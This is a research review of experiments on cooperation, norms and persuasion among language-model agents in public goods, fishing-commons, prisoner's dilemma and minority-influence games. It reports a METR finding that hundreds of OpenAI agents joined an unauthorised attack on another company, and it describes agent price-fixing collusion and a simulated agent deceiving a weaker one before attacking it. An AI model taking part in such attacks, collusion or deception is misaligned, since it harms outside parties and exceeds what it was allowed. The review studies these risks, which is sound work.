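The effect was smallest for Claude, where two modes of the same model were compared. The larger differences were between separate models, so they may partly reflect other changes in training. Even without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 seldom contributed in this one-off game, which has no later rounds in which others could repay a contribution, but it never free rode in the groups of seven.

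A repeated game changes this, but o1 still did badly. After ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents had earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started by contributing 95% of the time and o1 20%. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more until the gap had almost closed, while the group's overall contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 agents earned less in total.

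### When the prompt mentions the group

Some reasoning models make sacrifices for a group if the prompt tells them to consider the group. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 agents choose among nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 residents each. An agent's satisfaction peaked at 1 when its neighbourhood was half full, and fell by 0.02 for each resident above that level and by 0.04 for each resident below it.

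Suppose one neighbourhood has 20 residents and another has 30. A resident who moves from the emptier one to the fuller one raises its own satisfaction from 0.80 to 0.88. But total satisfaction falls by 1.28, because the first neighbourhood becomes emptier and the second more crowded. Moving back would lower the resident's own satisfaction by 0.08 but raise the total by 1.28.

Agents running on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, spread out perfectly evenly. Slightly over half of their moves benefited the group but not the agent that moved. Such moves made up only 0.3% of the total for o1-mini agents, and o3-mini agents made none. Populations of o1-mini and o3-mini agents stopped at about 86% of the highest possible satisfaction.

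R1 had never contributed in Li and Shirado's one-off game. The instructions probably account for much of the difference, since Li, Jia and Zhao told their agents to consider everyone's satisfaction as well as their own. The final distributions are clearer evidence than the percentages of moves, which may be based on small numbers because 225 agents placed at random are already spread fairly evenly and only a few need to move.

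Communication helped some of the less altruistic models. When agents could post messages on a shared board and vote for them, o1-mini's agents reached 93% of the maximum, up from 86%, while o3-mini's hardly changed. The most popular message among o1-mini's agents was a call for everyone to keep the neighbourhoods balanced by staying where they were.

### What restored cooperation among newer models

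In *CoopEval*'s one-off dilemmas, the newer models consistently defected, whether or not they reasoned first. *CoopEval* tested six models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* puts the models' average performance at 0.072, on a scale where 0 is the outcome if everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome. Only GPT-4o, which is much older than most of the others, sometimes cooperated.

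The same models did much better when the researchers changed the rules and left the agents' goals alone.

| | Average performance |
|---|---|
| **One-off game, no mechanism** | 0.072 |
| **Reputation, including the histories of past partners** | 0.227 |
| **Reputation, recent interactions only** | 0.321 |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.587 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 |

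In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If they sign a contract under which a lone defector must pay its partner 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. A selfish player should then cooperate whatever the other does.

Now suppose players can delegate their decision to a mediator, which cooperates if both delegate and defects if only one does. If both delegate, each gets 2. If one defects on its own instead, the mediator defects for the other, and both get 1. Delegating therefore never earns less than defecting and sometimes earns more.

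Repetition and reputation can also make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player, but the player has to predict how others will respond to its behaviour. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation worked better because agents could easily see how their choices would affect their payoffs. The agents expressed uncertainty about other players far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism. They also did worse with the longer reputation record. In the donor game, where successive generations had time to work out how to use the record, Claude's populations had cooperated more when donors could see further back.

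*CoopEval* tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so different designs could change the ranking. The agents also had to propose and vote on the contracts and mediators themselves, and a better way to agree on a reputation norm might have helped in the same way.

*CoopEval* then calculated what would happen if models with higher payoffs became more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out and performance fell to 0.021. Performance rose to 0.992 with repetition, 0.999 with contracts and 1.000 with mediation. Copying successful agents had favoured selfish users in the large groups that Willis's team studied, but those agents could not make agreements or tell which partners had defected. *CoopEval*'s calculation started with equal shares of all six models, so a population that began with mostly uncooperative models might end differently.

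Agents may also cooperate because they believe they are alike. If two players are certain to make the same choice, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating earns more. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave agents a score for how similar they were to their partners and found that this could induce cooperation, although the response varied greatly between models. The data behind the score made little or no difference. Tewolde reports that even random scores had much the same effect, and that agents tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models. Such cooperation would be easy to exploit, since a defector only has to seem similar. Agents that have come to write alike could also wrongly assume that they will choose alike, even if no one is deceiving them.

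### Uniform agents need not be cooperative

Instructions can make otherwise cooperative models selfish. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* gave the agents in its three-player public goods game either selfish or cooperative personalities. With selfish instructions, GPT-4o agents never contributed, Mistral Large agents contributed about 1% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents about 2%.

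The selfish agents also quickly began to behave alike. Differences between the three agents' moves fell sharply after the first round and almost disappeared by the end of the game. With cooperative instructions, the differences shrank slowly, and some agents were still contributing late in the game after others had stopped.

An agent instructed to be selfish has little to decide, because keeping the money earns more whatever the others do. Three selfish agents can therefore make the same choice independently. Cooperative agents have to decide what to do when a partner stops contributing. One may keep contributing, another may stop at once, and a third may wait to see whether the partner starts again.

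Some of the uniformity is also a matter of arithmetic. If three agents each contribute with probability *p*, independently of one another, they all make the same move with probability

*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³.

The chance of a match is 94% when *p* is 2%, but only 25% when *p* is 50%. Agents that almost never contribute will therefore nearly always match, even if they ignore one another, and agents that contribute 98% of the time will match just as often. A high rate of matching may mean that nearly everyone contributes, that almost no one does, or that the agents are coordinating.

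The experiment had only six to ten runs per condition, and the agents knew the game would end after ten rounds. By the last rounds, agents on all three models had become more alike, mostly because they had stopped contributing.

Uniformity and cooperation are therefore separate outcomes, and researchers have to measure both. Llama's agents in the groups of seven were uniformly generous, with 92% of their contributions at 15 tokens or more, while the selfish agents here were just as alike in giving little. The cooperatively instructed agents behaved less alike, but a group in which two of three agents contribute is better off than one in which all three give nothing.

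### Rules for a shared lake

Restraint is harder to get right than contribution, because agents that take too little can harm themselves. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had ten agents fish in a lake that could hold 300 fish. Each agent chose how much effort to spend fishing, from 0 to 1, and caught fish in proportion to its effort and the remaining stock. Each agent also had to eat a fixed amount every round and starved if it ran out of food.

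Each round, the agents could punish one another at a loss to themselves. They also saw each other's effort and results, and voted on a shared policy in ordinary language. They did not know the formula for their catch, so they had to learn from experience. A run ended when the lake was nearly empty, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

Some agents started with an altruistic norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The lake could produce up to 45 new fish a round in a rich environment and up to 15 in a harsh one.

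In the rich environment, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in how long groups survived, and the starting mix of altruistic and selfish agents for only 2%. DeepSeek-R1's groups often reached the 50-round limit, while those on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds. Groups on smaller models often survived longer if they began selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved.

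Altruistic norms helped the larger models' groups last longer in the harsh environment, but the smaller models' groups collapsed early whatever their norms. An instruction to show restraint can therefore help or harm, depending on how fast the stock renews and whether the agents can adjust.

Shared norms did not ensure survival either. By the end of a run, Claude Sonnet 4's agents held very similar norms, but they had settled on cautious fishing and were slow to try anything else. DeepSeek-R1's groups adjusted more. In one run that Gupta and colleagues report, the agents began with a policy of maximum effort, cut the level to 0.6 by round 10, and cautiously raised it after round 40. They also agreed to support members who were close to starving.

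To find out what sustained the groups, Gupta and colleagues removed voting, social learning or both. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B, and averaged the results over both environments and all starting norms.

| | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| **Neither voting nor social learning** | 16.2 |
| **Social learning only** | 17.6 |
| **Voting only** | 27.1 |
| **Both** | about 23 |

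Groups that started selfish and could vote but had no social learning lasted 38.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 for all four versions together. Voting evidently helped, while social learning added little by itself and may have reduced the benefit of voting. An agent that copies the most successful fisher may be copying someone who is emptying the lake, since overfishing brings in more fish until the stock runs out.

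The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. GPT-4o's groups seemed to need social learning as well. Each combination of conditions had ten runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The experiment provides less evidence about punishment. Gupta and colleagues switched it off only in a simulation with simple numerical agents, where cooperation then collapsed faster. In the settings they list for that simulation, agents also lose nothing by punishing others, unlike in the donor game. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether language-model agents would give up some of their own resources to enforce a norm, or whether their groups would fail if they couldn't punish.

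### Rivalry between teams

The theory of super-additive cooperation holds that repeated interaction and competition between groups promote human cooperation much more together than separately. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this theory with six agents that played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and could end a match early. In one tournament, every agent played all the others as an individual. In another, agents were split into two teams of three and played only members of the other team. In a third, combined tournament, agents belonged to teams but played both teammates and rivals. The table shows how often agents cooperated in each tournament.

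| | Repeated interaction | Team rivalry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 14B** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| **Phi-4 reasoning** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito 14B** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The combination produced the most cooperation for Qwen3 and Phi-4. It did not for Cogito, which also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game. Cooperation with a new opponent, whose team the agent did not yet know, followed the same pattern. Phi-4's rate was 29% in each of the separate tournaments and 43% in the combined one.

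Most of the increase came from agents cooperating with teammates, whom they never met in the rivalry tournament. In the combined tournament, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates. If all matches were equally long and Phi-4's agents still cooperated with rivals 13% of the time, a rate of 88% among teammates would be enough to produce the overall figure of 43%.

The instructions also differed between tournaments. Agents playing as individuals were told to aim for the highest personal score, but in the combined tournament they were also told to aim for the highest team score. Two teammates who cooperate earn 6 points per round for their team. If one defects they earn 5, and if both defect they earn 2. An agent that wants its team to score highly should therefore always cooperate with a teammate, even if no other team exists. Tonini and Galke could separate the effects of rivalry and instructions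 by giving agents the same team goal without a competing team.

### Who benefits from cooperation

Phi-4's agents were kinder to teammates than to rivals. Customers can also lose when suppliers keep to an agreed high price. Suppose two agents sell the same product to 100 customers who each buy one unit, and each unit costs 6 to supply. If both agents charge 10, they split the customers equally and earn 200 each. If one charges 9, it gets all the customers and earns 300, while the other earns nothing. If both charge 9, they earn 150 each.

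This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price at 10, so anything that helps agents cooperate in the usual version can help them here too. For instance, each seller could cut its price only after the other has done so. They could also sign a contract under which anyone who undercuts alone pays the other 160. If one seller kept the price high, the other would then earn 140 by undercutting and 200 by keeping its price high too. If one seller undercut, the other would earn 150 by doing the same and 160 by keeping its price high. Both sellers should therefore keep the price high, which would earn them a perfect 1 on *CoopEval*'s scale. Together they would make 100 more than if both charged 9, all of it paid by their customers.

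In this market, a selfish agent that undercuts its partner benefits customers. A model that free rides in every dilemma would undermine a cartel's price fixing as well as a fishing village's efforts to conserve its fish. Whether cooperation among agents is desirable therefore depends on what they are cooperating to do.

Harmful coordination also happens outside simple games. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on another company in July. Such coordination would count as a success on a test that measures only how well agents work together.

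Tewolde argues that evaluations should measure who benefits and who loses, and his group is studying whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without making collusion easier. A simple first step would be to add a bystander to each game, who receives a payoff but makes no moves, and to report the bystander's losses alongside the players' gains. In the market above, the customers would be the bystander, and their loss of 100 would be reported next to the sellers' extra 100.

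## Can a minority overturn a cooperative consensus, or create one?

People who run agents need to know how easily a few dissenters could end cooperation among them, whether that cooperation helps or harms outsiders. They may also want to know whether a few cooperative agents could start it in a population that lacks it. In theory, the right combination of newcomers can undermine any cooperative strategy. In recent experiments, a few language-model agents moved whole populations a long way toward or away from cooperation, although some of these experiments lack the comparisons needed to tell how much of the change the minority caused.

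### Why every strategy has a possible invader

In 1987, Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the players are likely enough to meet again. A pure strategy never chooses its move at random. In 1994, Lorberbaum extended the result to strategies that sometimes choose at random.

The proof relies on strategies that behave identically until a third one appears. For example, tit-for-tat and the more tolerant tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its partner defects twice in a row, always cooperate with each other, so neither earns more. Suppose a few players of suspicious tit-for-tat then join them. This strategy defects in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.

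With the payoffs used earlier, tit-for-tat and its suspicious version take turns exploiting each other and earn 25 points each over ten rounds. The tolerant strategy ignores the suspicious player's opening defection, so both cooperate from then on. The tolerant player earns 27 points and the suspicious player earns 32. The tolerant strategy can therefore replace tit-for-tat as long as a few suspicious players keep appearing. But once tolerant players are common, suspicious players earn more than the 30 points that tolerant players earn with one another, so the suspicious players multiply too.

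Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that something similar can happen to any pure strategy. Whatever an established strategy does after an unexpected move, a different response would earn more against some possible newcomer. A variant that differs only in that response does as well as everyone else until that newcomer arrives, and better afterwards.

The proof doesn't establish how long cooperation will last. A strategy may survive for a very long time if the newcomers that could undermine it never appear. How long cooperation lasts in a population of language-model agents therefore depends partly on which strategies the models actually produce.

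### How unconditional cooperators let defectors in

Unconditional cooperators can also undermine tit-for-tat. Both strategies earn 30 points in the ten-round game, so copying favours neither, and the share of unconditional cooperators can grow by chance.

Suppose this share is *u* and everyone else plays tit-for-tat. A rare defector earns 50 points from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a reciprocator, for an average of

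50*u* + 14(1 − *u*) = 14 + 36*u*.

This exceeds 30 when *u* is above 4/9, or about 44%. Past that point a defector earns more than the cooperators around it, and defection spreads.

For a game of *n* rounds, the threshold is (*n* − 2) ÷ [2(*n* − 1)], which is a quarter for three rounds and just under a half for a thousand. Longer games make it much easier for reciprocators to replace defectors, but never protect a population in which more than half the players cooperate unconditionally.

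In a small population, unconditional cooperators can easily become common enough by chance for a defector to do best. In a group of 12, a lone defector earns more than anyone else if five of the other 11 players are unconditional cooperators. If one unconditional cooperator appears among reciprocators, its strategy has a one in five chance of spreading to five players before it dies out. In a group of 100, a lone defector needs 44 unconditional cooperators to earn the most, and the chance of the strategy spreading that far is one in 44.

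Reciprocators can recover before the invasion ends in universal defection, because they earn 9 points against a defector while unconditional cooperators earn nothing. If the population reaches 30% defectors, 30% unconditional cooperators and 40% reciprocators, then reciprocators earn 23.7 points on average, defectors 23.6 and unconditional cooperators 21. Reciprocators then start to become more common again, and the drift can begin again. Imhof and colleagues found cycles among these same three strategies.

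Mistakes can turn the drift into a steady push. Suppose each ten-round match contains one accidental defection, equally likely to come from either player and in any round. The average scores are then:

| | Against a reciprocator | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator earns** | 27.25 | 30.40 |
| **Unconditional cooperator earns** | 28.15 | 29.50 |

After a mistake, two reciprocators retaliate in turn until the match ends. An unconditional cooperator never retaliates, so against a reciprocator it earns 0.90 more than another reciprocator would. Against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 0.90 less than a reciprocator would. Copying therefore favours unconditional cooperators until they make up half the population, which is above the 4/9 at which defectors can invade. If mistakes are rarer, unconditional cooperators spread more slowly but still reach half.

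Mistakes hurt tit-for-tat more in a very long match. However rare the mistakes are, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. Strategies that sometimes forgive, or that accept retaliation after their own mistakes, do better. Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes can even make some strategies evolutionarily stable. Mistakes keep producing situations in which apparently identical strategies behave differently, so fewer variants can spread unnoticed.

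The drift might show in the agents' written strategies before it shows in their moves, for example if "help those who help others" gradually became "help others". But an invasion also requires a defector, and language models may rarely produce one. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports that 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and all Llama agents sharing a common resource behaved as the same cooperative type. In experiments with people, roughly 30% of participants are free riders.

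None of the 540 agents in that pilot study took the maximum, not even the 141 that could stay solvent only by taking a lot and would have harmed nobody by doing so. Between 22% and 32% of those agents became insolvent. If defectors are this rare, a population can keep cooperating for a long time without anyone learning whether it could withstand a defector.

### Punishment can protect any norm

Punishment can defend cooperation against defectors, but it can protect harmful norms just as well. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in their 1992 paper "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups".

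Suppose that an agent gives up 2 points a round by following a norm, and that the others punish violators by taking 5 points from them. A lone violator saves 2 points but loses 5, so it ends up 3 points worse off whether the norm is to contribute 2 points to a useful common fund or to destroy 2 points' worth of its own food.

Agents usually lose something by punishing others too, so they may obey the norm and leave the enforcement to others. Boyd and Richerson considered a strategy that also punishes those who fail to punish. If an agent loses 1 point by punishing and 5 by failing to punish, it does better by punishing. A population can then keep following a norm that all its members would be better off without.

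Enforcement can still erode unnoticed. If everyone obeys, agents that would never punish a violation earn as much as those that would, so they can spread by random drift. Occasional mistakes help prevent this, because each accidental violation reveals which agents fail to punish it.

### Extremists in a population of 104

The critical mass of committed agents needed to overturn a consensus depends on the consensus's basin of attraction. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the two were linked in populations of language-model agents choosing between conventions, where the critical mass was perfectly correlated with the maximum extent of the basin. As the populations grew, the critical mass approached the value predicted for an infinite population.

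Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, studied committed minorities on more realistic subjects. They placed 104 agents in a network where each had about six neighbours, and usually made five of the agents extremists. They instructed each extremist to keep its answers at one end of a seven-point scale and to recruit others. The other agents had ordinary personas and kept diaries they could read in later rounds. A run ended when the ratings had nearly stopped changing, or after five rounds.

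In an election scenario, the extremists supported an outsider candidate and spread claims of fraud. After each round, the agents rated six statements on topics such as their willingness to vote or to share an unverified story. The table shows how far the population's average rating moved toward the extremists' ratings, compared with a survey taken before the agents interacted. The extremists' own fixed ratings account for about 0.2 points of each figure.

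| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 2.85 | 2.78 | – | – | – |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 2.84 | 2.89 | – | – | – |
| **Qwen3.6-Plus** | 2.89 | 2.86 | – | – | – |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2.53 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

After the first round, Claude's agents had moved almost as far as the others, but they then largely reverted while the extremists were still campaigning. Chen and colleagues found no refusals or disclaimers in the transcripts, so the safety training that makes models decline requests doesn't explain the difference. The agents may have reconsidered when they reread their diaries, which a run without diaries could test. Claude's ordinary agents still ended 0.74 points closer to the extremists than they had started.

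A second scenario, about a financial crisis, varied the number of extremists. The average drift after five rounds was nearly the same with one, five and ten extremists (2.80, 2.83 and 2.83). Agents may have passed the panic on, so that it eventually reached everybody even from a single extremist. But five rounds of writing about failing banks might also have alarmed the agents without any extremists. Chen and colleagues surveyed the population without extremists only once, before the interaction began, so they could not measure its drift.

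The agents' other answers are better evidence that the extremists had an influence. The election extremists opposed electoral reform as a trap, an odd position for people who think the system is corrupt, yet average support for reform in GPT-5.5's population fell from 4.8 to 2.6. In an epidemic scenario, willingness to be vaccinated fell from 5.3 to about 2.3 when the researchers placed extremists at random. Agents left alone would have had little reason to move this way. The drift in the epidemic scenario ranged from 3.1 to 3.7 depending on where the extremists were placed and how their messages spread, and nearly all of it happened in the first round.

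Only the last scenario, a five-round prisoner's dilemma, had a full comparison without extremists. Each agent played all its neighbours every round and could recognise them. Five agents that always defected reduced overall cooperation from 95.4% to 83.0% for GPT-5.5, and from 77.9% to 65.4% for GLM-4.7. Chen and colleagues do not report results for Claude in this game.

Much of that decline comes directly from the defectors. They made about 5% of all moves, and their partners made another 5% in response to them. But even if those partners never cooperated with a defector, GPT-5.5's ordinary agents cooperated with one another at most about 92% of the time. A little distrust therefore seems to have spread to games without a defector.

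The defectors would also have done badly if agents had copied successful players. A defector whose partner stopped cooperating after the first round earned 9 points over the five rounds, while two steady cooperators earned 15 each. The defectors persisted because their instructions kept them defecting, so the experiment shows how much harm a fixed minority can do but not whether defection would have spread.

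### When a role model turns selfish

A single prominent agent may have more influence than several ordinary ones. *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) placed seven GPT-4o agents alongside an exemplar called Elder Yuri for 30 days. Yuri was cooperative and far healthier than the others, who were instructed to look up to him. Each day the agents could gather food, share it, form alliances, overuse resources or rob one another. They then read a digest of the day's events and updated numerical ratings of how much they valued each action.

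The researchers added the ratings for sharing and alliances and subtracted those for exploitation and robbery, which gives a score between −4 and 4. The score for agents that started with selfish characters rose from −0.16 in the first five days to 0.88 in the last five. The score for initially prosocial agents rose from 0.26 to 0.90, so the two groups ended with almost the same score.

In another version, both groups grew more cooperative at first, with the prosocial agents scoring consistently higher. On day 15, Yuri became selfish and began to exploit and rob others, and both groups' scores fell sharply. The prosocial agents then recovered, perhaps because they still had their prosocial instructions, while the selfish agents kept declining until the end. Part of the selfish agents' cooperation evidently depended on Yuri's example.

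The selfish agents also seem to have responded to whether cooperation worked. When Yuri's cooperative actions always failed, the selfish agents' score rose only from −0.65 to −0.60. But the prosocial agents also began that version at about −0.6, much lower than in the original experiment, so the two versions may have differed in something besides Yuri's success. Each version had only three runs.

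### One trained agent among untrained ones

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, tested whether one agent could make a group more cooperative by arguing for cooperation. Two teams of five played ten rounds of a game similar to the prisoner's dilemma. Each team gained 3 points if both cooperated and lost 3 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 6 and the other lost 6. Three rounds counted three, five and ten times as much. Before each round, team members spoke in turn, then chose the team's move by majority vote.

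The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on arguments for cooperation that a larger model had written. They then put this "seed" agent in a team with four untrained copies of the model. On scenarios the training had not covered, the team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. Training the seed on general reasoning problems instead raised the rate to only 41%.

A seed also votes, which matters in a team of five. Suppose untrained agents vote independently and favour cooperation 36% of the time. The team will then cooperate in about 25% of rounds. If one member is a seed that always votes to cooperate, only two of the other four have to agree, and the rate rises to about 45% even if the seed persuades none of them.

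To isolate the effect of argument, Hsing and colleagues let the seed announce its vote but give no reasons. Cooperation fell from 62% to 38%. But the same test gave a rate of only 50% for teams with three or four silent seeds, even though that many seeds should have won every vote. The two teams' combined score was exactly 0 with either number of seeds. The 50% rate and the score of 0 would both make sense if the seeded team always cooperated, its opponent always defected, and the rate was an average over the two teams. In that case, the 38% is not comparable with the 62%.

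Results from larger teams are more convincing because one vote counts for less. In teams of ten, a single seed raised cooperation from about 40% to between 98% and 100% in the two scenarios tested. It had nearly the same effect in teams of 15. One agent cannot win those votes by itself, so its arguments must have changed how others voted. The effect varied more between scenarios in teams of five, where one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a scenario about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war.

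The seeds also influenced other models. One Qwen seed raised cooperation among Llama 3.1 agents from about 65% to 92%, with smaller and less consistent gains for Mistral. A seed trained to argue for defection lowered cooperation in a Llama team from 62% to 13%. A single agent may therefore be able to reduce a population's cooperation as easily as increase it.

The kind of cooperation that spread is also a concern, because the seed was in effect recruiting unconditional cooperators, and others gain by defecting against such players. The researchers removed arguments for retaliation from the training data, and according to a note in their appendix, the main experiments used an opponent that always defected. Against such an opponent, a team that always cooperates loses 150 points, while one that always defects loses 75. Cooperating raises the two teams' combined score from −150 to 0, but it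 leaves the seed's own team 75 points worse off.

### Whether the effect outlasts the seed

Hsing and colleagues waited until teams were cooperating steadily, then replaced the seeds with untrained agents.

| | Cooperation before removal | Cooperation after removal |
|---|---|---|
| **One seed** | 92.6% | 64.3% |
| **Two seeds** | 98.1% | 69.0% |
| **Three seeds** | 100% | 82.5% |

Cooperation fell but remained well above the 24.8% for teams that had never had a seed. That comparison probably overstates the seeds' lasting effect, because the researchers removed seeds only from teams that had already become cooperative, and such teams may have been easier to persuade. Cooperation lasted best in the stories about a pandemic and AI safety. The AI safety story is better evidence, because untrained Qwen agents had scored −42 there when the researchers were choosing their models, compared with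 138 of a possible 150 in the pandemic story.

The software deleted each round's discussion, so the remaining agents could not reread the seed's arguments. But they could still see that their team had been cooperating, and may have just kept doing so. Hsing and colleagues suggest testing the same agents in a new game, which would show whether their cooperation carries over.

The trained model was also tested in Sugarscape, a trading simulation in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Successful trades rose from 21.6% of encounters in a population of only untrained agents to 91.5% in one of only trained agents, and survival to old age rose from 13% to 85%. Both populations had the same instructions to be exploitative. This shows that the training carried over to another setting, but not whether a minority of trained agents can influence the rest, because neither population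 was mixed.

Mixed populations had much weaker results. The researchers gave trained agents altruistic instructions and placed them among untrained agents with neutral ones. Trades between trained and untrained agents usually succeeded. Trades between two untrained agents, which would show whether cooperation had spread, succeeded as follows:

| Share of trained agents | Whole simulation | Late in the simulation |
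|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| **20%** | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| **40%** | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| **50%** | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Overall, the untrained agents hardly changed how they treated one another. The late improvement with 50% trained agents may reflect learning, but many agents had died by then, and those that traded well were more likely to survive. In the team game, every member hears the seed's argument before voting, whereas in Sugarscape a trained agent meets one partner at a time. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two games' results, although the games differ in other ways too.

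### How many uncaring agents a community can survive

A minority can also destroy a cooperative community without persuading anyone. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated community called CIVA to study how its survival depends on its members' values. In the main experiments, 25 GPT-4o agents each chose one of three factories to work in every day and shared the output with their co-workers. They could also send messages, give resources away or attack one another. An agent that couldn't cover its daily needs died. The community began with a shortage, because the agents needed about 25 units a day and the factories at first produced about 17 if the agents spread out evenly.

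The researchers used short prompts to strengthen or suppress one of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. For example, the prompt suppressing benevolence described agents as indifferent to others' needs and focused on their own advantage. When all agents lacked benevolence or concern for security, the population soon collapsed. Strengthening the desire for power kept the population small. To the researchers' surprise, removing respect for tradition made the community more stable.

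Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of agents that received a prompt, testing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They measured survival as the average population over the run divided by the starting population. They report that survival fell abruptly when about 25% of agents lacked benevolence or about 75% sought power, but their appendix puts the tipping point for benevolence nearer 50%. Five levels with three runs each are too few to locate a threshold precisely. According to the appendix, these runs started with 15 agents, so 25% would be about four agents.

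A separate analysis estimated how many agents the community could lose before collapse became likely. For each population size, the researchers calculated the average change by the next day. The population stayed steady at one high level and tended to fall toward zero below a second, lower level. The estimate is the difference between the two levels.

| | Distance between the two population sizes |
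|---|---|
| **No change in values** | 19.0 |
| **Without benevolence** | 5.4 |
| **Without desire for power** | 11.2 |
| **Without respect for tradition** | 21.4 |

A community without benevolence would be at risk after losing about six members from its steady level, compared with about 19 in the original community. Suppressing the desire for power also made the community more fragile, so a value that sounds harmful can contribute to stability. These figures are estimates based on natural fluctuations in the populations. The researchers did not remove agents from a settled community to see whether it recovered.

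The tipping points here concern survival, not belief. The prompts fixed each agent's values, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether uncaring agents made others less caring. One agent without benevolence sent reassuring messages to a weaker agent before attacking it. Attacks like this can ruin a community even if every other member remains committed to helping. The thresholds also depend on the scarcity built into the simulation and, the researchers warn, on the model.

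### Which tests of stability the experiments ran

None of the four experiments ran all the tests that a claim of stability requires.

| | Different starting points | Recovery | Invasion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chen and colleagues** | Not tested | Not tested, as extremists stayed throughout; Claude's agents partly recovered anyway | Fixed extremists that nobody could copy or persuade | Up to five rounds |
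| **Liao and colleagues** | Selfish and prosocial followers | Partly tested, as the exemplar turned selfish and stayed so | Not tested | 15 days after the change |
| **Hsing and colleagues** | Several models and scenarios | Tested only by removing the seeds | Fixed seeds arguing for cooperation or defection | The rest of a ten-round game |
| **Zhang and colleagues** | Five shares of agents with a given value | Estimated, but not tested by removing agents | Not tested, as prompts fixed all values | 50 or 100 days |

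The largest omission is an invader whose strategy spreads when it earns more. The 4/9 threshold suggests a test in which researchers set up large populations where 20%, 40% or 60% of agents cooperate unconditionally, the rest reciprocate, and no agent makes mistakes. They could then add a few defectors and let agents copy whoever earns most. The populations would look identical before the defectors arrived, but defection should die out in the first two and spread in the third.

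## Do worldviews pass between AI agents as culture does between people?

In Hsing and colleagues' team game, some cooperation continued for at least a few rounds after the trained agents that had argued for it were gone. Among people, a way of treating strangers can last for centuries because each generation learns it from the one before.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) follows research on cultural evolution in defining culture broadly, as any information that individuals get from one another, including beliefs, skills and norms. By that definition, even an agent that repeats another's last message takes part in culture. A worldview must meet stricter conditions to resemble a human tradition.

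Suppose two groups of agents run on the same model. One starts with notes that recommend trusting strangers, and the other with notes that recommend suspicion. Every so often, a new agent replaces an old one, reads the group's notes and rewrites them. If the first group still treats strangers better than the second does after all the founders have gone, the groups have separate traditions.

This outcome depends on four conditions. The two groups must start with different views (variation), because otherwise nobody could tell where the newcomers got theirs. There must be a way to pass the views on (inheritance), which here is the notes. Each rewriting must preserve enough of the content (fidelity), and the effect on behaviour must last after the agents who wrote the original notes have left.

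### Copying and reconstruction

According to cultural attraction theory, which goes back to the anthropologist Dan Sperber, people partly recreate information when they pass it on, rather than copying it exactly. Someone who retells a joke, for example, keeps the point but makes up most of the wording again. Perez and colleagues explain that these changes are non-random and that, over many retellings, they can lead to more stable forms, called attractors.

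For example, a note might advise agents to help strangers unless the stranger speaks first. An agent that copies the note keeps this odd exception, but one that reconstructs the note may drop the exception, because nothing else it knows explains it, and write "be kind to strangers but stay alert". The next agent then writes much the same. The advice looks stable, but the later agents might have written it without any note.

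A view that stays the same along one chain of agents could therefore result from either copying or reconstruction. Researchers can tell which by starting several chains with different views. Copying preserves the differences between chains, while reconstruction makes the chains converge. If all the chains end with the same view, the agents have not inherited the founders' differences.

### The telephone game

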